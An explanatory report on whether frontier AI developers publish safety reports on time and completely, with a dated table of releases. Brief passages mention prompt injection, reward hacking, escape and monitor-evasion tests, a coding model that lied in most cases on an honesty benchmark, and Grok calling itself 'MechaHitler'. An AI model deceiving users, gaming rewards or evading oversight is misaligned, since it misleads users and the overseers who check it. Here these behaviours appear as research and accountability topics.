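# Voluntary safety disclosures for frontier AI models: are they complete and on time without a legal mandate?

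## What are system cards, and what have AI companies promised to publish?

A system card is a report in which an AI developer describes how it tested a model for safety, what safeguards it added and why it judged the model fit to release. The leading American AI companies usually publish one when they launch a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Outsiders depend on these reports because the developer runs most of the tests itself, often before the public knows the model exists. Until 2026, almost nothing in US law required a company to publish one. Companies instead made promises to governments, mostly in 2023 and 2024, and wrote their own policies.

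The documents have several names, including model card, system card, technical report and risk report. "Safety report" is the general term for all of them.

### From model cards to system cards

Model cards came before system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine-learning model should attach a record of one to two pages. Nearly all of the group worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference on fairness in January 2019. They were mainly concerned about bias. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial software for face detection and criminal justice, but only after customers had started using it. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing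 how a part performs under different test conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues saw no equivalent for models.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions for which performance might differ), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The main section is the quantitative analyses, where the developer breaks down error rates by age, sex or skin type and then by combinations of these. The paper includes example cards for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments.

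Model cards were voluntary from the start. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to publish them because a card helps potential users choose between models. They also allowed for trade secrets, acknowledging that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and that the template did not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques.

A two-page card suits a model with one job, but large online services combine many models with filters, databases and rules, and a card for each model leaves out how they work together. In February 2022, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* introduced a format for the recommendation and ranking software behind the company's products. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, described a system card as an overview of a system's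 components, how they interact and how the system uses data, including protected information. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), the reasoning was that risk arises in the whole chain from data to model to product.

OpenAI used the same name in March 2023 for something closer to today's documents. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card that describes the dangers OpenAI found in GPT-4 (convincing falsehoods, greater skill at giving illicit advice, "risky emergent behaviors"), the measures it took before release and its work with outside experts. OpenAI concluded that those measures were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". The card treats unequal error rates, the focus of the 2019 template, as one topic among many and gives more prominence to misuse.

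System cards have become much longer since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, released in September, has more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The review uses the term "model card" for this document, although the title on its cover is "System Card".

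These documents have no common format, and their labels are a poor guide to their contents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares documents from five developers. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, while Google's for Gemini 3 also has sections on architecture and sustainability. OpenAI's for GPT-5 has the most extensive safety evaluations of the five, including red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) by several outside organisations. Across a wider set of 100 model cards, technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones were often present less than half the time. These figures measure only whether a topic appears, not how thoroughly it is covered.

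A risk report has a different purpose from a system card. It is part of a company's safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, is not tied to a single launch and has a section on models the company had not released. It is organized as an argument in numbered claims, with evidence under each claim and a list of limitations. The first claim is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is much shorter and lists the most important points about the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model, and it is also the first section of the full system card.

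### Inside a card from November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two configurations of one underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. On 11 November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which goes through the system card in order. The outline below follows the card's numbering.

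Section 1 summarises how Anthropic trained the model. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference from earlier cards.

Section 2 contains the dangerous-capability evaluations under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Anthropic compares the results with capability thresholds, the levels at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. In one exercise, participants used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they could not have completed the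 task in 16 hours without the model. However, no submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. The company decided the model had not reached CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds.

The same section covers autonomy, including whether AI is speeding up AI research. It contains a report on the model's capabilities by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and an update on the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic wrote that update as a list of changes since its previous assessment, so readers also need the earlier document.

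Section 3 covers cybersecurity, and section 4 covers safeguards and the handling of harmful requests. Section 5 covers the model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision. Its topics include prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

The largest part of Mowshowitz's outline is Section 6, on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic looked in training for reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score without doing the task. It also gave the model impossible tasks to see how it would react, and reported what the model did during pilot use. It ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and tested for escapes from the closed environments where the model runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute contributed its own tests. Other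 subsections cover the model's internal workings and its ability to evade monitoring. The card also includes an assessment of model welfare, meaning the model's possible interests.

### Timely and complete

In this report, a system card is timely if the developer publishes it by the day the public gets access to the model. It is complete if an outsider can tell from it what the developer tested, how it ran the tests, what it found, and what it then decided.

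The first test measures the publication lag, which is the number of days between the public's first access to a model and its first safety report. The day of access is a natural starting point because Mitchell and colleagues wanted documentation to accompany a release, and because customers and security teams have to decide about a new model when it arrives. Preview releases, which companies label experimental or limited, also count as public access, since people can use and misuse them as they would a finished product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in 2025, and the public could use it for weeks before a model card appeared.

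Companies now revise their cards after publication, which makes the cards harder to date. Two days after the card for Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic added a changelog that corrected the description of one result and replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures. OpenAI (2026) added newer versions of some alignment evaluations to the GPT-6 Astra card, a web page, on 22 September and an appendix about a new product on 29 September. These revisions are useful, and dated entries make them easy to follow. But timeliness depends on the version available on the first day, which an appendix added weeks later cannot make complete.

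A report can be on time and still come too late for some purposes. OpenAI disclosed on release day that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 edition of that framework calls for safeguards against a Critical capability during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy the model. Someone who first learns of the rating at launch could not have asked about those safeguards while the model was being developed.

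The biology exercise in Anthropic's November card is complete by the definition above, because a reader can find the task, the method, the scores and the decision. A reader cannot work out how the scores led to the decision, however, and Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have put the model over the threshold. He agreed with Anthropic about CB-2 but disagreed about a threshold for autonomy, pointing to a METR estimate, then a few days old, that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would. In his view, the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. The definition is deliberately modest and requires only enough information for readers to have this argument, not to settle who is right.

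### The wording of the pledges

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under the sixth, they promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to cover the company's safety tests, the model's main weaknesses, societal risks such as bias, and what adversarial testing had found. OpenAI reprinted the whole list on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains the same sentence on publication.

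That sentence leaves several gaps. It does not define "significant", so a company can treat an upgrade as too minor to need a report. "Public releases" excludes internal deployment, a company's use of a model inside its own business. "Within scope" refers to an earlier clause that limits the commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. This could mean the frontier as it stood in July 2023, in which case the commitments soon covered every flagship model. It could also mean a frontier that moves with the industry, in which case they exclude a model that only equals the best one on the market, however dangerous both may be.

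Companies also kept discretion over what to publish, promising results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Some exception of this kind is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but the company alone decides what it covers. The introduction to the commitments places testing before release, but the pledge sets no deadline for publishing the results, so a company could publish them three months after launch and still keep its word.

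The G7 countries adopted similar language a few months later. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), their leaders agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. The code's third action includes "publishing transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases". Like the White House text, the code leaves "significant" undefined, and it doesn't define "meaningful" either. It goes further than the White House text by covering "the most advanced AI systems" without requiring that a model outperform everything already on the market, and by calling for developers to keep their reports up to date.

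The G7 code is weaker as a promise. Governments wrote it as "voluntary guidance" for organisations that "may endorse" it. It uses "should" throughout and introduces its list of what a report should contain with "for example". The G7 did commit to developing ways to monitor whether organisations followed the code, and the first public reports under it appeared on 22 April 2025, almost eighteen months after its adoption. CAIDP's list of organisations that filed reports includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school, but not Meta or xAI.

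The third pledge came out of a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that it and the Republic of Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 companies, including firms from China and the Middle East. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the text, titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Each framework was to set out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and commit it not to develop or deploy a model if it could not.

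This was the only one of the three pledges with a deadline, and the deadline applied to the framework. The Seoul text is vaguer than its predecessors about individual models. The signatories affirmed the heading of the White House's sixth commitment, a general promise to tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it, but left out the sentence about a report for every significant release. Instead, they promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their risk management, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company again decides whether the exception applies, and it can now consider its own commercial interest. It should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors" such as its home government, "as appropriate". The scope is wider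 than in 2023 because it includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals them is now covered.

In their own frameworks, the companies mostly make promises about conduct. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks under nine headings, from capability thresholds to rules for updating the policy. None of the headings is the publication of test results. The closest is accountability, which METR describes as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. An outsider can check a promise like OpenAI's only by seeing the evaluation that placed the model above or below the threshold, so the value of the framework depends on the safety report that comes with each model.

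These documents also contain terms that are open to interpretation. Google's framework provides for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the campaign group the Midas Project, reports that Google upgraded the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 in February 2026. Its score on a reasoning benchmark reached 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which looks like a material increase on any ordinary meaning of the word. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that the company had done further safety evaluations before the launch.

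A company can also change its framework whenever it likes. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report opens with a list of amendments to the Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report, including changes to the dates that risk reports cover, the scope of redactions and how the company reviews the reports. Listing the changes is good practice, but the company still sets the terms of its own disclosure. Several companies have since loosened their original promises.

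None of these pledges carried a penalty. The White House described its commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. None of the pledges named a body to judge compliance or set a standard for judging it. Researchers who later scored companies against the White House pledges had to write their own scoring criteria.

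### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise is the easiest to check, because the test is whether each company had a framework by the French summit of February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed on 7 February, days before the summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty signatories. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them signatories.

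| | Framework published by December 2025 | No framework in METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| Signed in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | MiniMax, 01.ai |

Ten months after the deadline, ten of the original sixteen companies had published something and six had not. In February itself, the number that had published was ten or fewer. The American companies with the best-known frontier models are all in the middle column. Some of them had started early, as companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The right-hand column includes all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the leading developer in France, which hosted the February summit.

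Besides publishing a framework, the signatories had agreed to set thresholds and, in extreme cases, to stop developing or deploying a model. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks; those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. That is not necessarily a breach, since the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. The commitment to stop leaves less room for interpretation. Nine frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only Cohere's had neither, and METR notes that it emphasises risks in particular fields of use and is not limited to catastrophic risks.

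xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how little it took to meet the deadline on paper. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the summit, but Gallagher describes the draft as consisting largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, and Gallagher counts xAI as six months late on that basis. A tally of companies with a document online in February would have counted it as on time. The August version did contain something an outsider could check: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

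## How often have safety reports been late or missing?

A week after xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. According to Gallagher, the company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could dispute this because they had the score. When a safety report is late or missing, people are already using the model while outsiders lack the results they need to challenge the company's decision.

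The table below covers 27 releases by six developers from January 2025 to early December 2026. Most of the dates come from launch announcements, press coverage and the safety reports. For several models, the only date is a month given in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the companies' model cards into trading cards. "Not established" means that the exact day is unknown, not that the report was late.

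| Developer | Model | First public access | First safety report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep Research | early 2025 | weeks later | weeks, exact number not established |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | none planned | no report |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | by 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | not established | not established |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 |
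| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | none of its own | no report |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | none of its own | no report |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | not established | not established |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |
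| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | not established | not established |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | not established |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | by 11 November 2026 | 0 to 2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgrade) | 12 February 2026 | none of its own | 7, if the Gemini 3.1 Pro card covers it |
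| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | May 2026 | not established |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (limited), 13 October 2026 (everyone) | October 2026 | not established |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | by 10 November 2026 | not established | not established |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 (announced) | not established | not established |
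| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 | by 9 April 2025 | not established |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | not established | not established |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | none by 17 July 2025 | not established |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | not established | not established |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4-Pro | August 2026 | not established | not established |

### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

Early in 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds. OpenAI published the system card weeks later, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The article mentions no explanation from OpenAI. Publishing the card late satisfies the White House pledge, which sets no deadline, but people used the agent for those weeks without any published account of its risks.

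In April 2025, OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. But it also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, although they were below the level at which it would have considered the model unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, noted that without a report nobody could know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level.

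OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because a weaker model would probably pass the tests for dangerous capabilities if a stronger model from the same company has passed them. But this is a reason to write a short report saying so rather than no report. A weaker model can still be easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and the many benchmarks on which o3 beat GPT-4.1 may not include the ones that matter for safety.

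Whether OpenAI broke its White House pledge depends on what "frontier" means in it. OpenAI owed the public a report on GPT-4.1 if the word means the frontier as of July 2023, but not if it means the frontier at the time of each release. OpenAI's explanation holds only under the second reading, and no outside body had the authority to decide which reading was correct.

OpenAI was on time with its stronger models that same week. It released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April and published their safety report by the next day at the latest. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covered a model that isn't the company's strongest. The card is about two models, Astra and Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its launch page, OpenAI calls Astra its "new frontier model" and Sol an efficient model for everyday work. By the reasoning it used for GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have left Sol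 out.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented delay is Google's. PauseAI, a campaign group that organised a protest over the case, gives a dated timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use. It advertised the model as its most capable so far, one that "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety testing.

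Google gave two explanations for the missing report. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental". Both explanations can be true, in which case Google had test results when it opened the model to the public and withheld them because it had labelled the release experimental.

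Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, considered two possible explanations. Google might have had a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. The more worrying possibility was that it hadn't finished safety testing before the release, and perhaps still hadn't three weeks later. Google's statements contradict the second explanation, but outsiders had no document to check them against.

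Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse, because anyone could use it. Google partly limited what people could do with it but offered it widely to American college students, according to Kahn and Nolan. The White House pledge applies to "public releases" and has no exception for experiments.

On 16 April, 22 days after the first release, Google published a six-page model card. That day it also began offering the model as a "preview", which PauseAI considers essentially the same as the experimental version. Bankston called the card "meager" and said it left out key results, such as those from red-teaming to see whether the model would help with bioweapons. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised a more detailed technical report when the final version of the model family became generally available, and said it would publish such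 a report "once per model family".

Bankston also worried that under a policy of one full report per model family, Google might never publish separate results for fine-tuned versions. These are models trained further for a particular purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity, and they can behave very differently from the original.

The longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the first release. By then the dispute had shifted to who had tested the model. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer the question. The first version of the model card did not mention external testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external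 testers" without naming them. According to PauseAI, the technical reports from the next two months did not name them either.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access to a model and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable for every future release. They also wanted it to name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model and to give the test dates. One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a "dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

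Google replied on 29 August that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through safety checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". This partly answered *Fortune*'s April question, but Google still did not name the other testers or describe their work.

The case against Google is stronger on some promises than on others. Google did publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the White House pledge sets no deadline. Google also promised in Seoul to assess risks before deployment. It says it did, and even PauseAI accuses it only of violating the "spirit" of that commitment. Google's record on its promise about external testers is harder to defend, because it left a direct question unanswered for almost five months. It could point out that the Seoul text has no deadline either. But the text allows exceptions to its promise of public transparency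 only when disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, and Google claimed neither. Under the lawmakers' definition of deployment, the report would have been due on 25 March whatever Google called the release, which would have prevented the first part of this dispute.

### Llama 4 and Grok 4

Meta had published its model card for Llama 4 by 9 April 2025, and the criticism concerned its contents. Kahn and Nolan described it as similar in length and detail to Google's six-page document. Meta met the White House pledge's basic requirement to publish a report, but critics doubted that so short a document could cover the evaluations and risks the pledge lists. The coverage includes no reply from Meta. Timing matters for a model like Llama 4 because anyone can download it, and Meta cannot recall the copies if a later test finds a problem.

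xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report. More than a year earlier, in Seoul, it had committed to transparency about its models' capabilities and risk assessments, though it had never joined the White House commitments. By 17 July it had published nothing and had not answered questions about whether a system card existed, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Earlier Grok models had also come out without published safety tests.

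The only explanation came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He denied that xAI had skipped safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but a system card is supposed to answer these questions, and Hendrycks did not answer them.

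Users soon found problems themselves. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, including ones about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and answered "MechaHitler", a name an earlier version of Grok had used for itself during a series of antisemitic posts. xAI publicly explained both faults, changed the model's instructions and posted the details on GitHub. This disclosure was useful, but it came after the release and in response to complaints.

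xAI broke no specific promise when it released Grok 4 without a safety report, because the Seoul text does not promise release-day reports. But it is hard to see how xAI was providing "public transparency" about its risk management when it published no results and invoked neither of the permitted exceptions. The company has since produced documents for some later models, including Grok 4.1.

### One report for several versions

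Companies also leave gaps when they upgrade a model, or sell a more powerful setting of it, and rely on the original model's safety report. When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card, saying that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3".

The system card for GPT-5 has a fuller version of this argument. GPT-5 Pro is GPT-5 Thinking with more computing power, which it uses to work on a problem along several lines at once. OpenAI decided that its results for GPT-5 Thinking were "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro and did not repeat most of the tests. It did test GPT-5 Pro in biology, because GPT-5 Thinking was already close to the High threshold there and extra computing power can raise scores.

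In *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) report that no system card covered OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. They discovered this after Mahajan accidentally ran a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did much better than expected. On questions about scientific figures, it matched Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6, even though Opus had tools and Pro did not. They noticed the system card was missing when they looked for OpenAI's own results to compare with theirs.

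They found the same situation with GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026 with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. Their median guess was that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best for at least two months at some biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful applications.

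The post has weaknesses, some of which the researchers corrected. They first described the Pro versions as separate models and thought that nobody had noticed the problem before, but added a correction after readers pointed them to OpenAI's statements on o3-pro and GPT-5. They also thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of the filters OpenAI places on its models. One reader noted that users can roughly imitate a Pro setting by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model pick the best answer, so tests of the ordinary model might already account for some of the extra capability.

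But OpenAI's own exception for biology in 2025 shows that the ordinary version is not always a good enough proxy. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI ran a similar check on GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing it or decided that none was necessary. Miles Brundage objected to the missing o3-pro results because the idea of a *system* card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He would have accepted a plain statement that OpenAI had not run the full assessment because it expected little difference. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's results on the same charts as the others. This is a reasonable request for a setting that OpenAI sells to people who want "maximum performance on complex tasks".

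The White House pledge allows OpenAI to say that a new setting is not a "significant" release, or that the existing card already covers it. But a card that omits the strongest version on sale is incomplete, because outsiders cannot learn from it what the company tested in that version.

Google made a similar argument about the Deep Think upgrade of 12 February 2026, saying that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. This suggested to Gallagher that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google referred people who asked to the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

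A group that campaigns on the issue inferred this from the timing and the scores, and Google's spokesperson had said otherwise. But Google's position is awkward even if the inference is wrong, because its framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, whichever model produces it. The additional evaluations that Google later mentioned would satisfy the framework, but the public's only evidence of them was Google's own statement. The upgrade was also a good candidate for a "significant" release under the White House pledge, and Google published no report on it at launch.

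In May 2026, Google put the same-family argument in writing. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relies on the assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then the most generally capable model in the family, which had reached none of the critical levels in Google's framework. Google judged that Flash had no "material increases in performance" relevant to severe risks and was therefore unlikely to reach those levels either. Because earlier models in the series had come close enough to the critical level in cybersecurity to set off an alert, Google ran extra tests in that area and found Flash below that level.

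This is a better way to rely on an earlier report, because readers can see the argument and its exception. But they need several documents to follow it. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data and known limitations, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for severe risks.

### Counting from the preview or from general availability

The length of a delay depends on when the count starts, as Gemini 4 Argon shows. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Google planned to widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) reported that Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October.

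The cover of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives only October 2026 as its date. Google probably published it on 13 October, the date of Dragan and Popa's (2026) post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. If so, and if Google had not issued a shorter card earlier, the lag is 13 days from the limited release and zero from general availability. A different publication date in October would change both figures by the same number of days.

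Argon's publication lag is 13 days because the definition includes limited releases. This is strict, since the first users were vetted defenders and Google was still testing the model, so the public had little chance to misuse it. Counting from 13 October would be defensible for Argon, but using a later release date would be much less defensible for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use from the first day. Its lag is 22 days from the experimental release but zero from the "preview" of 16 April, although the model was essentially the same.

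OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, and its system card was on time for the first users and came out before wider access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. The next day, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had access and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days.

### The record by company and year

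Of the 27 releases in the table, eight had a safety report within two days of release. Seven had a late report, no report as of the last available date, or no report of their own. The dates for the other 12, including Argon, are not exact enough to place them in either group.

OpenAI has the most on-time reports and also the most late or missing ones. The reports for its main models were on time in every case where the day is known: o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has the same date as that model's release. The GPT-6.2 card came out on the launch date given in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The late or missing reports were for an agent, a model OpenAI did not consider to be at the frontier, and two Pro versions.

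Anthropic has no late report in the table. Its launch post for Claude Fable 5 already referred readers to the system card for the alignment tests. The card for Fable 5.2 was public by the time Mowshowitz reviewed it two days after launch. The card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, but the exact day of release is not established. The table has no Anthropic models from 2025, so it cannot show whether the company did better than its rivals that year. In July 2025, Nolan singled out Google and OpenAI, not Anthropic, as companies that had released models before their system cards.

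Google's record is uneven. Its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was three weeks late, it published none specific to the Deep Think upgrade, and its report for Gemini 3.1 Pro was on time. It has since released models quickly. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and opened it to developers and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Gemini 4 Neon followed eight days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). The dates of their safety reports are not established. The report for Argon is at least 90 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

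There is too little information to judge whether Meta, xAI and DeepSeek reported on time in 2026. Free Systems lists Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro by month, and presumably had some document to read for each, but its index does not show when those documents appeared. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so a late report would not break that pledge.

Of the 2025 releases with a known outcome, five of seven had a late or missing report, compared with two of eight in 2026. The real improvement is probably smaller. Journalists and campaigners investigate missing reports and record the dates, while ordinary releases with a card attract less attention, so the disputed cases of 2025 are overrepresented. The lag between release and report is also unknown for ten of the 18 entries from 2026, and a few late reports among them would change the result.

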